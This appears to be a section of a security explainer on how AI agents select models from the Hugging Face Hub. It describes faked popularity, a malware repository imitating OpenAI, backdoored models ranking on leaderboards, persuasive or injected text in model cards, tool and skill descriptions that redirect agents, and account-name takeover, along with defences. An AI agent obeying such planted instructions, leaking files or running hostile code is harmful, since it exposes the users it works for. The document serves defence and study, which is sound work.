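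The Hub also counts requests that ask for information about the file without downloading it. Software often sends these requests to check whether its saved copy is out of date. A company with a thousand servers that check every morning could add a thousand downloads a day while using a single copy of the model.

Hugging Face doesn't correct for this in the figures that publishers see. A note in its *Publisher Analytics* states that they are not deduplicated by user. An organisation on the most expensive plan can pay extra for logs that would let it estimate the number of separate downloaders, but only for its own repositories. An agent considering somebody else's model can't get this information. For datasets, however, the Hub counts everything that one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

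Download counts for different kinds of models aren't fully comparable either, because the Hub counts different files for different libraries. For GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, every model file counts, so one person copying a whole repository may add several downloads. A model that people use can also show zero downloads if it lacks a file that the Hub counts, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*.

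The download count in the agent's listing covers only the last 30 days. The Hub also keeps an all-time total, which should never fall, but it fell for several models in June 2026. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that the total for one Qwen model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen by about 10%. Someone replied that it was a known issue the team was working on, but did not give the cause.

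A download count that stays very high for years still means that many programs probably depend on the model and that many people have had a chance to notice a fault. It is weak evidence that the model suits a particular job. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded, with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, was a compact model that measures how similar two sentences are. Only one of the top ten was a model for generating text.

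### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

In May 2026, a malicious repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, describes the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation.

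The copy differed from the original mainly in telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, the attack failed without a visible error.

The fake repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The median among the 3,000 most downloaded Hub models in Friedman's data was about 197,500 downloads in a whole month.

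HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and its evidence on the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that left likes, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only 10 fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script two weeks earlier. Several of those repositories were named after popular model families.

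The download count doesn't separate people from programs, so nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many of the 244,000 downloads came from potential victims. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

An agent relying on the usual signals would have had good reason to choose the fake. The description accurately described the genuine model, the link worked, and the popularity figures were excellent. The listing shows an agent the number of likes but not the names of the accounts that left them, so the agent would not have seen the clearest evidence of fraud.

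A combination of fields might still have raised suspicion, since a repository that is less than a day old and has hundreds of thousands of downloads deserves a closer look. But this can't be a reason to reject a model automatically, because a genuine release from a famous laboratory may grow just as fast. It is more useful to check whether the account belongs to that laboratory, which can't be determined from the download count or the card.

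### Tools that choose a model for the agent

Some tools choose a model by a single field. *hf-model-downloads* (m-ric, 2024), a small tool by a Hugging Face employee, takes a task such as text classification, asks the Hub for a list of matching models sorted by downloads, and returns the name of the first. The agent receives only that name, without a date, publisher details or licence. In a category with few popular models, a download count like the fake repository's could be enough to put a model first.

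The `hf` command-line tool leaves the agent more choice but also steers it towards popular models. Its help text ends with sample commands because agents copy an example much faster than they work through a description. The first example in the help for listing models sorts them by downloads and keeps the top ten.

Hugging Face's *HuggingFace Best Model Finder*, the instructions for an agent skill called `huggingface-best`, describes a more elaborate method. The agent works out the user's task and hardware, picks relevant tests from the Hub's official list and fetches the top 15 models from each leaderboard. It then looks up the size and licence of the 10 to 15 best candidates.

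Next, the agent removes models that are too large for the user's machine. As a rule of thumb, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 8 billion parameters at normal precision, or 32 billion when heavily compressed. The agent then sorts the remaining models by score and shows the user a table of the top five to eight. It marks the first model with a star and offers to run it.

Using a relevant test is better than counting downloads because it gives some evidence of a model's ability. The size filter also relies mostly on the files themselves, but if the size isn't in the files, the agent takes it from the model's name, which the publisher chose. The licence comes from the publisher's tag. None of the steps checks who published the model or how old the repository is.

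The agent also falls back on popularity when scores are missing. If no test fits the task, it may search the Hub and sort by trending score, the ranking in which the fake OpenAI repository came first. If every leaderboard fails to respond, it looks for popular models and tells the user that the results reflect popularity. That warning is helpful, but it leaves out how easily someone can fake popularity.

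*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends models by combining evidence from metadata, model cards and community discussions. It covers 71,274 models and shows how much each criterion contributed to a recommendation, so a person can see why a model was recommended. In 44 test scenarios, it did about as well overall as four commercial AI assistants.

The evaluation tested whether a system suggested the models that published research had used for the same purpose. HugSelect's top ten included 61% of those models, or 91% when another model from the same family counted as a match. This is a sensible test of relevance, but not of safety. HugSelect's accuracy depended most on the functions it extracted from repository text, and publishers write most of that text. A more transparent ranking therefore still depends on honest descriptions, and a publisher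 could word a model card to influence the tool that reads it.

The paper also warns that assistants which recommend models from memory may invent names, as they do with software packages.

### Who supplies leaderboard scores

Many leaderboard scores on the Hub come from the models' publishers, so they are not independent judgements. Hugging Face's team once ran a central ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which aimed to provide reproducible scores as a check on publishers' marketing. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now describes it in the past tense.

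The Hub introduced a different system on 5 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). Each model's scores are now stored in its own repository, and the page for each test gathers them into a leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* presents this as a way to decentralise reporting and open it to everyone. The system began with four tests, and the company planned to add more.

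Publishers can add scores to their own repositories directly. Anyone else can propose a score for any model, and Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that the proposal appears on the model's page with a "community" badge while it awaits a decision. A valid entry needs only the name of the test, the task and the score. The date, a link to the test's records and notes on how the tester ran it are optional. The leaderboards combine scores from publishers and outsiders, according to a guide from EvalEval, a coalition that works on AI evaluation.

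Publishers have more power than outsiders over which scores appear. If a publisher disputes an outsider's score, Hugging Face lets the publisher remove it by closing the proposal, so an independent tester's poor result may disappear. The people who maintain a test can hide a model from their leaderboard if they doubt its results, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

The leaderboards show only base models by default. This keeps out thousands of near-copies, but a fine-tuned model that isn't declared as one might appear as a base model.

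A "verified" badge is considerably better evidence. It means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard evaluation program and that the score carries a cryptographic proof of this, so the publisher can't just type in a higher number. The badge doesn't show that the test questions were absent from the model's training data, or that the model behaves well outside the test.

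Agents can already see which scores are verified. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists verification status, submitter and source among the fields a program receives for each entry. The `huggingface-best` skill fetches the verification status but sorts by score alone and omits the status from the table it shows the user. An owner could ask the agent to put verified scores first, or at least to label unverified ones. How much this would help depends on how many models have a verified score for the relevant task.

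### An experiment with malicious models on leaderboards

A model with a genuine leaderboard score may still be harmful. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could hide unwanted behaviour and still rank well.

In a survey of 24 leaderboards for different kinds of AI models, 13 accepted submissions from outsiders and 17 used public test material. Public material lets others check the results, but it also lets a publisher prepare a model for the exact questions. One prominent leaderboard, MTEB, accepted scores that publishers had calculated themselves.

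The researchers then trained six altered versions of existing public models, each with one hidden behaviour. They measured how often the behaviour appeared before and after the change. They also calculated offline where each model would rank on a leaderboard, without submitting any of them. Two of the six were text-embedding models, which search engines use to find documents related to a query.

| Type of model | Hidden behaviour | How often it appeared, before and after | Rank before and after |
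|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Puts negative documents first for a chosen brand | 18.2%, 97.7% | 57, 26 |
| Text embedding | Favours documents with a chosen web link | 18.5%, 93.5% | 57, 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0%, 89.9% | 59, 27 |
| Text generation | Gives children's poems an American setting unasked | 0%, 83.0% | 59, 39 |
| Text to speech | Reads text about a chosen brand in a sleepy voice | 16.9%, 98.7% | 15, 20 |
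| Text to image | Adds a sportswear logo to clothing | 0.9%, 96.9% | 6, 4 |

Five of the six models rose in the rankings while carrying the hidden behaviour, and the sixth fell by only five places. The phishing example is close to the shop owner's situation, since that model would behave normally until somebody asked it to summarise product reviews. A model built to cause harm can clearly still rank highly. A verified badge wouldn't necessarily rule this out, because the altered models could earn their scores in a real test.

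The experiment is weaker evidence of how many people such a model would reach, because the researchers didn't measure whether anyone would download it. An agent using `huggingface-best` looks only at the top 15 models on each leaderboard, and of the six altered models, only the image generator, which ranked fourth, would have been among them. But the Hub's leaderboards can also filter by size, and an agent that applied this filter first might see a small model much nearer the top. The text generation rankings came from a single science test, so they may not carry over to leaderboards that combine many tests.

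A malicious publisher may not need a high rank, because it can borrow the reputation of a well-known model. Suri and colleagues found that fine-tuned, compressed and otherwise derived versions received over a third of text-generation model downloads in the month they examined. In May 2025, one individual's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as the 316,000 for the original. There is no suggestion that this version was harmful, but its download count shows how readily users accept a familiar model from an unfamiliar account.

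Leaderboards that rank models by users' votes avoid fixed test questions but are vulnerable to dishonest votes. In an offline simulation, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand such votes could shift the ranking on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt and have since strengthened their defences.

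### How much weight each field can bear

An agent has to narrow millions of repositories to a few. Imperfect signals are good enough for that, but not for deciding which model to run. In the table below, "narrow only" means a field can help an agent build a shortlist but shouldn't count as a reason to trust a model on that list.

| Field | Who sets it | What it is evidence for | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
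| Name | Publisher | Where the files will come from | Narrow only, until a check confirms who owns the account |
| Creation date | Hub | Age of the repository, not of its current files | Compare with popularity, and look closely at sudden success |
| Downloads | Hub | Requests for certain files in the last 30 days | Narrow only |
| Likes and trending rank | Account holders; the Hub calculates the rank | Attention, which may be fake | Narrow only |
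| Task and library | Publisher, or the Hub from the files | Intended use and the software needed | Narrow only, then try the model on real examples |
| File format and size | Hub, from the files | What a download contains and whether it fits the machine | Can rule a model out |
| Licence | Publisher | The terms that the publisher claims to offer | Can rule a model out; check the base model's terms before use |
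| Declared base model | Publisher | Claimed origin | Narrow only, until a comparison of the weights supports it |
| Training data on the card | Publisher, sometimes through a language model | Claimed origin and likely strengths | Narrow only |
| Unverified test score | Publisher or any account holder | Claimed ability | Narrow only; look for the test records |
| Verified test score | A test run on Hugging Face's service | Ability on that test | Can support a choice on ability, but not on safety |

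## Descriptions written to sway the agent

After an agent shortlists models, it usually reads more about each one, mostly in text written by the model's publisher. This text can mislead the agent in two ways.

A persuasive description makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a model to sort reviews, and two models do this equally well, but one has a modest model card and the other has a card full of praise. The agent may pick the praised one every time. It would still be doing what the owner asked, but its choice would depend on the publisher's wording.

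In prompt injection, the agent mistakes part of the text for an instruction. A model card might contain text telling any agent that reads it to change a setting on the laptop or send a file somewhere. The agent could then do this without the owner asking, even if it goes on to choose a different model.

A model card can do either because it is a text file, named README.md, that the agent reads in the language model's context, the same stream of text that contains the owner's request. Developers train language models to give the owner's words more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and no hard barrier separates the card from the request.

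An agent may also read text that a person doesn't see. Websites show a formatted page, which can leave out passages in the raw text that agents often read. HiddenLayer demonstrated this with a GitHub README that looked normal to a person viewing the project. The coding tool Cursor read the README's hidden instructions, searched the user's files for keys and sent them out without asking. An owner who checks a model card in a browser may therefore miss text that the agent will read.

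Some tools routinely load model cards into the agent's context. Snyk audited one such skill, which collects results from Hugging Face model cards and leaderboards, and rated its prompt injection risk as medium (*hugging-face-evaluation*, 2026). The rating reflects the skill's exposure to text written by strangers, not a known attack.

### Identical tools with different descriptions

The best-controlled experiments on persuasion use tools, which are functions an agent can call, such as a weather lookup. The language model sees each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not its code.

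In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took test questions that each came with one suitable tool. They added a second tool with the same function, edited its description, and counted how often a model used each tool correctly.

The order of the tools strongly affected which one the models used. When both had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran every question in both orders, which made 516 test cases for each comparison. This bias could also affect agents on the Hugging Face Hub. They often sort results by downloads, so an inflated count would also move a model up the list.

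With several edits to a tool's description combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of 12.2 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was 11.2 to 1. Adding one sentence raised the ratio above 7 to 1 for both models. GPT-4.1 still handled about 80% of the questions correctly, so an owner who checked only the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

Results varied more across the full set of ten models. On average, the combined edits produced a ratio of only about 3 to 1, while the most effective single type of edit reached 11 to 1. That edit worked best on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, which correctly used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and never the original. But the combined edits gave the edited tool only a narrow lead on o4-mini, 45.4% to 37.8%. Extra reasoning did not by itself protect the model, and a test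 on one model is a poor guide to results on another. Most of the ten models were small, with under 10 billion parameters.

The edited tools in that experiment were harmless. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, tested tools that collect private data. They simulated ten kinds of work, including IT operations and portfolio management, gave each agent invented personal details, and told it not to disclose them. The attacker could publish a tool and write its metadata, but couldn't see the agent's instructions.

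Across four language models, agents called the attacker's tool in 81% to 95% of cases when the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools. Without this knowledge, the success rate ranged from 23% with GPT-4o-mini to 83% with Gemma-3 27B. A simpler baseline attack still succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases with an informed attacker, so much of the effect doesn't depend on a sophisticated method.

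Someone who publishes a model is closer to the informed attacker, because they can guess the agent's task and look up the competing models, which are public. For example, an agent that opens the card of a review classifier is almost certainly looking for one.

The agents also completed most of their tasks, so the data theft would not have shown up as a failed job. With an informed attacker, the three open models completed at least 97% of their tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 86%.

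### Skill registries, from search to final choice

In the tool experiments, the attacker's option was already among the agent's choices, but on a registry, the attacker's model has to appear in the search results first.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested search and choice separately, using 100 real skills from ClawHub. In the choice test, an agent received a task and two versions of a suitable skill whose descriptions differed by one sentence. Across four models, including GPT-5, with 2,000 trials each, the agents picked the edited version 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. That ratio of about 3.5 to 1 is a large shift for one sentence, though well below the highest ratios for tools.

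To test search, the researchers added a short text to each skill's file and ranked the altered skill against 20 popular skills in the same category. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases. They then simulated ClawHub's ranking, which also counts downloads. An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat its comparison in 74% of cases. One with no downloads did so in 94% of cases when the competing skills were also brand new, but in only 40% an hour later. Counting downloads therefore gives some resistance to this manipulation, unless the attacker also inflates the download count.

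In *MetaCascade*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested search and selection together. They sampled 1,540 skills from four repositories, changed only the metadata, and ran 7,690 tasks that had not been used to write the new text. For each task, a search returned five skills, and an agent running GPT-5.4 picked one. The attack counted as a success only if the search returned the altered skill and the agent chose it.

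The altered skill ranked in the top five in 92.8% of cases and first in 49.8%. The whole attack succeeded in 74.2% of cases, averaged over two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. The altered text therefore affected both retrieval and the final choice.

Earlier attacks are a more informative comparison than chance. They were tested on the same tasks, and the best of them succeeded in 38.7% of cases. Random choice among five skills would have selected the altered one at most 20% of the time, but the researchers generated the tasks from the sampled skills, so an unaltered copy would probably have beaten chance too.

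The same altered descriptions worked with four other language models, at rates from 60% to 86%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need to know which model an agent runs on.

### Cases where the wording had little effect

Exaggeration may work less well when many tools do it. In one test in *MPMA* (2025), eight tool servers competed for the same job, and six had manipulated names or descriptions. Three of the five language models chose a server with an ordinary description, and their stated reason was that it was the most straightforward option. The test covered only one kind of tool, so this is weak evidence.

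*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that, in small models built to pick one option from a list, adding a persuasive sentence to an option's description got that option chosen only about 2% of the time. These models seem to choose mainly by an option's name, which also means that an honest developer can't guide them with a careful description. An extra option that copied the right answer's description under a different name fooled them more often, and was chosen 18.7% of the time by one model and 11.6% by another. A defence against boastful text may therefore do little against look-alike repositories.

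### Instructions placed in documentation

Evidence on prompt injection is more relevant to model cards, because researchers have tested it in README files. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) used 500 real README files with added instructions meant to make an agent leak private files while installing software. The highest success rate was 85%, against a commercial agent. Model cards often contain setup steps too, so an agent has a similar reason to follow instructions in them.

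Harmful instructions work better when they look like part of the agent's task. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which openly harmful instructions never succeeded against coding agents with strong defences. The same harmful content got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was placed in documentation that the agents reused.

Agents inside large companies also act on documentation that nobody has checked. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 files that websites publish for language models to read, 120 of which pointed to unregistered packages or web domains. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that reported back when they ran. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed.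 Records from the machines showed that agents including Claude and Codex were involved. The agents had followed documentation that was outdated or mistaken, not malicious.

An attack built for one agent may fail on another. *Trojan Horse* (2026) found that poisoned repositories worked much less often on agents they weren't built for, but still often enough for the attacks to be practical.

Like the model card, a chat template can carry instructions, but these reach the downloaded model rather than the agent that chose it.

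### How far the results apply to models

No public experiment appears to have tested whether altering a model card changes which repository an agent chooses. The closest work, by Joonbakhsh and colleagues, measured the relevance of recommended models but did not test whether a publisher could manipulate the recommendations.

Persuasive wording in model cards is likely to have some effect on an agent's choice, because comparing model cards is much like comparing tools or skills. The problem also isn't limited to software. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested biased wording in choices among research papers, products and job candidates, and concluded that it easily sways language models. Some of the options it tested were deliberately inferior, whereas the tool and skill experiments mostly compared options of equal quality.

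The size of the effect is much harder to predict. When the two tools were identical, only their descriptions and order could affect the choice. Real models differ in size, age, supported languages and test scores, and an agent that gives these facts enough weight is harder to sway. The `huggingface-best` skill, for example, sorts mainly by leaderboard score, so a boastful card would have little influence on its ranking. An agent that opens three cards and picks the one that sounds best is much easier to sway.

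Quoting the 12 to 1 ratio as a risk for model choice would be misleading. Researchers could test that risk directly and fairly simply by putting the same weights in two private repositories, changing one card, and asking an agent to choose between them, with the order reversed in half the runs.

### What defences at the point of choice achieve

The easiest defence is to tell the agent in its prompt to reject anything with suspicious metadata. Mo and colleagues measured how often agents called a malicious tool with and without such a warning.

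| Language model | Informed attacker, no warning | Informed attacker, warning | Uninformed attacker, no warning | Uninformed attacker, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 77.1% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

The warning helped noticeably against an uninformed attacker but very little against an informed one. It slightly lowered the share of completed tasks, by 0.5 to 4.8 percentage points. When the attacker combined an attractive description with an injected command, the agents called the tool at least 95% of the time, and the warning made no useful difference.

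The researchers also tried having a model rewrite the user's request to remove any injected text. This changed the success rate of the description-only attack by at most about five points in either direction, which is unsurprising because the manipulation was in the tool's metadata, not the request.

Asking an agent a specific question may work better than giving it a general warning. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, an agent installed a package with a misspelt name and then, when asked whether it had verified the package, described in full the checks it had skipped. Before an agent chooses a model, its owner could ask which of the model card's claims it has confirmed, though a question helps only with the danger it mentions.

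Asking an agent to inspect a suspicious repository is itself risky. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AI Now Institute got Claude Code and Codex to run hostile code while the agents were checking it for security problems. Both agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands.

Wen and colleagues tested four filters that act between the agent's search and its choice. Two reorder search results, and two look for malicious skills. On average, the filters lowered the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 63.3%. The most effective one, a scanner, lowered it to 54.7%.

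An agent can compare candidates by structured fields alone, such as file size, date, licence and verified scores, without opening their model cards. It then can't be swayed by descriptions like those in the persuasion experiments. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, a model that couldn't see the descriptions would have been choosing between two equivalent tools, and would probably have chosen based on their order. The agent should therefore receive the candidates in random order, or choose twice, with the order reversed the second time.

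Publishers can still influence the agent through names and tags, which they also write. A program can limit this by replacing each name with a number during the comparison and accepting only tags from a fixed list.

Hiding the model card reduces the agent's usefulness more than a warning does. The card may be the only place to learn that a sentiment model was trained on English film reviews, which a shop with Dutch furniture reviews needs to know. Hiding the card makes most sense when the agent has several candidates that already fit the task.

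A separate process can read the model card and pass only fixed fields to the agent choosing the model, so that the agent never sees the card itself. This process has no passwords, command line or internet access. It might return the language as a standard code, the licence as an item from a list and the training data as one of several categories. An ordinary program rejects any other answer.

An injected instruction that takes over the reader can at most put a wrong value in a field. This makes the agent safer, but only to the extent that the design keeps untrusted text away from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MINDGUARD* that existing designs of this type, such as CaMeL, fail against poisoned tool descriptions because they assume that the planning component sees only trusted text. A reader that returns a free-text summary would have the same weakness, because the summary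 could carry the publisher's instructions to the agent.

False claims that fit the form get through too, such as a publisher's lie about the training data. The reader also makes its own mistakes. When Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange model cards, it added or misread something in about 10% of sections. The shop owner pays for an extra model call per card and loses any detail the form has no field for.

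**Inspecting the decision.** Wang and colleagues' MindGuard measures the language model's attention while the agent decides on a tool call. Attention is the internal weighting that links each new piece of output to earlier parts of the context. If the description of a tool that the agent isn't calling strongly influences the call, MindGuard treats this as a sign of injection.

It detected poisoned calls with an average precision of 94% to 99%, a score that is high when a detector finds real attacks with few false alarms. It also identified the responsible tool in 95% to 100% of cases and took less than a second. The agent keeps all the text it would normally read, so it loses little usefulness.

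However, MindGuard needs access to the model's internals. The company that runs a closed model could use it, and so could anyone running an open model on their own machine, but a customer who pays for Claude or GPT could not. MindGuard also doesn't address persuasion. Wang and colleagues leave out cases where the agent calls the attacker's own tool, and choosing the attacker's model because of a flattering model card is a case of that kind.

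Faghih and colleagues doubt that making language models less sensitive to wording will solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how each tool behaved in earlier use, collected by a trusted third party or a network of agents. The shop owner can collect similar evidence on a small scale by labelling fifty reviews and running the last two or three candidates on them. A flattering model card can't raise a model's score on this test, but the agent has to download and load every model tested.

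## Confirming the publisher, the name and the version

An agent that has chosen a model has little more than its name, such as `Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct`. Before downloading, the agent should check that this is the name its owner meant and that the expected organisation controls the account. After downloading, it should check that the files are the ones somebody reviewed. The account check should come first because a file check can confirm that the download is an exact copy even when an impostor published the original.

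### Is this the intended name?

An agent can confirm that it has the right repository only by checking a source outside the registry. If the shop owner asks for a particular OpenAI model, the agent can check OpenAI's website to find the right repository. If the owner wants any small model that sorts reviews, there is no particular model to confirm, and the agent can only decide which publishers to accept.

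Guessing the account name from memory is unreliable. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent, popular GitHub projects. An agent that searches the Hub first doesn't have to guess, but it may find several similar names.

In 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 models on the Hub with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. Only about 164 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics, so the 1,574 are names to examine rather than a count of attacks. Of 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had look-alike names, and the researchers saw explicit malicious intent in about 14 of those (4.8%).

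These numbers probably leave out some impostors, because an imitation of a new or specialised model would not resemble any of the hundred most downloaded models. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 even kept the real model's name and changed only the account.

Look-alikes are also harder to detect automatically among models than among software packages. A small change to a popular package name is a warning sign, but honest model publishers routinely make small changes to indicate a different size or version. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, concludes that detectors built for packages will catch some model look-alikes and miss others.

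### When a local path leads to the Hub

A program can also request a model from the Hub by accident. Hugging Face's usual loading function, `from_pretrained()`, accepts either a folder on the user's machine or the name of a repository, and a path like `checkpoints/some-model` could be either. If the folder is missing, the function looks on the Hub for a model called `some-model` from an account called `checkpoints`, and whoever owns that account decides what the user receives.

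Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* names this weakness after dependency confusion, a similar problem with packages. Checkmarx, a security company, found the weakness in code from two very large companies. One company's official code sample was meant to load a model from a local folder, but the developers had not included the model with the code. The company fixed the sample within a day of hearing about the problem.

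Checkmarx registered `checkpoints` and several other common folder names as account names to keep attackers from using them. Other users had already registered some common folder names, but Checkmarx found no malicious activity in their accounts.

An agent that sets up someone else's project could easily run into this, since shared code often leaves out large model files. The download would appear to succeed. If the program allows remote code, the account's owner can run code on the machine. Otherwise the user gets a stranger's model, which may be harmful in other ways.

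If a model should already be on the machine, putting `./` before the path or setting `local_files_only=True` makes the function look only on the local disk. An owner who expects no downloads at all can switch the library to offline mode. None of these measures helps when the agent intends to download a model.

### Abandoned accounts that strangers can take over

A correct name may still lead to the wrong publisher, because account names on the Hub aren't permanent. In 2025 Unit 42 reported that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name and recreate its models under the old addresses. Programs that request a model by name then receive the new account holder's files.

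After a deletion, requests fail until somebody takes the name, and those failures may alert users. A takeover after a transfer is harder to notice because users see no interruption. When a company moves its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The redirect keeps working even if the company then deletes its old account. But if a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, that model replaces the redirect.

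Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer models from Hugging Face. On both, the researchers found models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it as a customer would.

The code gave the researchers remote access to the machine that ran the model. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Microsoft's, they got the permissions of the Azure service running the model, which could have given an attacker a foothold in the customer's environment. The researchers removed the code after each demonstration.

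Vertex AI displayed a green tick beside the models it offered to show that Google had checked they could run on the platform. A customer could easily have mistaken the tick for approval of the publisher.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks customers from deploying them. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no specific fix by either company and write that the risk remains. Hugging Face could prevent this kind of takeover by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts, though legitimate new users could then never use those names.

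The weakness extends beyond the two platforms. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that request models under names a stranger could register, but it describes no real attack that used one. Directories of agent tools have the same problem. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified 304 GitHub accounts whose owners had renamed them, which let anyone register the old names and take over the tools listed under them.

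### What a verified badge certifies

Some organisations have a "verified" badge on their Hugging Face page. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, the badge appears when an organisation has a verified domain name and requires an administrator to approve new members with email addresses at that domain. In the forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, someone replying for the company wrote that it reviews these domains before the badge appears.

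The badge is therefore good evidence that the account is connected to a particular internet domain. It doesn't show that the domain belongs to the company the agent's owner has in mind, since an impostor could buy a similar domain. It also doesn't certify any individual model, and someone who steals a member's login can upload files to a verified account.

A missing badge is weak evidence against a publisher. Hugging Face describes the feature as part of its Team and Enterprise plans, which a university group or an individual developer may not have. Agents may also miss the badge because it isn't among the eight values that the `hf` tool lists for each repository.

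Even a well-known organisation may not control the account under its own name. In May 2025, Kastner told other developers of the Debian operating system that the `debian` account on Hugging Face did not seem to be linked to the project's domain (*Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, 2025). After contacting Hugging Face, Kastner created a temporary account, `DebianOrg`. Nothing suggests that the holder of the `debian` account meant harm, but an agent choosing between the two by name alone would probably have picked the wrong one.

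A better check is to start from the organisation's own website and follow its link to the Hub. An impostor can link to the real organisation, as the fake OpenAI repository did by linking to OpenAI's documentation, but can't easily make the organisation's website link back. This check takes an agent one extra web request. It fails if the website is out of date or the organisation has abandoned the linked account.

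Verifying who owns an account also doesn't prove who uploaded its latest files. Since June 2026, Hugging Face has let publishers upload from build systems such as GitHub's without storing a login token there, an option similar to those npm and PyPI offer. This removes one secret that an attacker could steal, but an attacker who controls the build can still publish.

### Pinning a download to one version

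Next, the agent has to make sure it gets the same files each time. It can do this by pinning, which means asking for one exact version instead of the newest. The table uses a small Qwen model as an example.

| What the agent specifies | Example | What a later download brings |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | `Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct` | The newest files |
| Name and branch | `revision="main"` | The newest files on that branch |
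| Name and commit | `revision="7ae557604adf…"` | The files from that commit, or an error |
| Name, commit and file hashes | The same commit, with a recorded SHA-256 value for each file | The same files, or a mismatch that the agent can detect |

A branch is a movable label, and `main` normally points to the newest version. A commit identifier is a 40-character code that Git calculates from the repository's contents and history, so in practice the publisher can't change the files without changing the code. A file hash works similarly for a single file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 64-character value from a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file changes that value.

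A branch can look like a pinned version because both go in the `revision` setting. An agent that writes `revision="main"` appears to have specified a version but has no protection against later changes.

*ASCENT* (2026), a paper on how language models handle long texts, is a good example of strict pinning. The researchers loaded the Qwen model in the table from that commit and recorded the weight file's size (988,097,824 bytes) and SHA-256 hash. Their programs recalculated the hash before loading the model and stopped if it had changed.

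If an agent checks only a hash of the weights, it will miss any change to the chat template or a Python file. The commit identifier covers those files too, and an owner who wants a separate record can hash every file in the repository.

Pinning also protects well against namespace reuse. A stranger who takes over an abandoned name can't upload different files under the old commit identifier, so a pinned request fails. But an agent trying to finish its task may respond to the error by retrying without the identifier, which would fetch the stranger's files. A program that blocks unpinned downloads is therefore safer than an instruction to use pins.

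If an agent pins the newest commit as soon as it finds it, the owner is protected from future changes, but that commit may already be harmful. It makes more sense to download one commit, test the model on the shop's reviews, and then record the commit and hashes for use in every later run.

Pins also keep out improvements. If the publisher fixes a fault, the shop keeps using the faulty version until somebody reviews the new one. Each pin covers only one repository, so an adapter and its base model need separate pins.

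*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) already listed commit identifiers and organisation verification among Hugging Face's defences, and found the defences incomplete or not widely adopted.

### How model signing works

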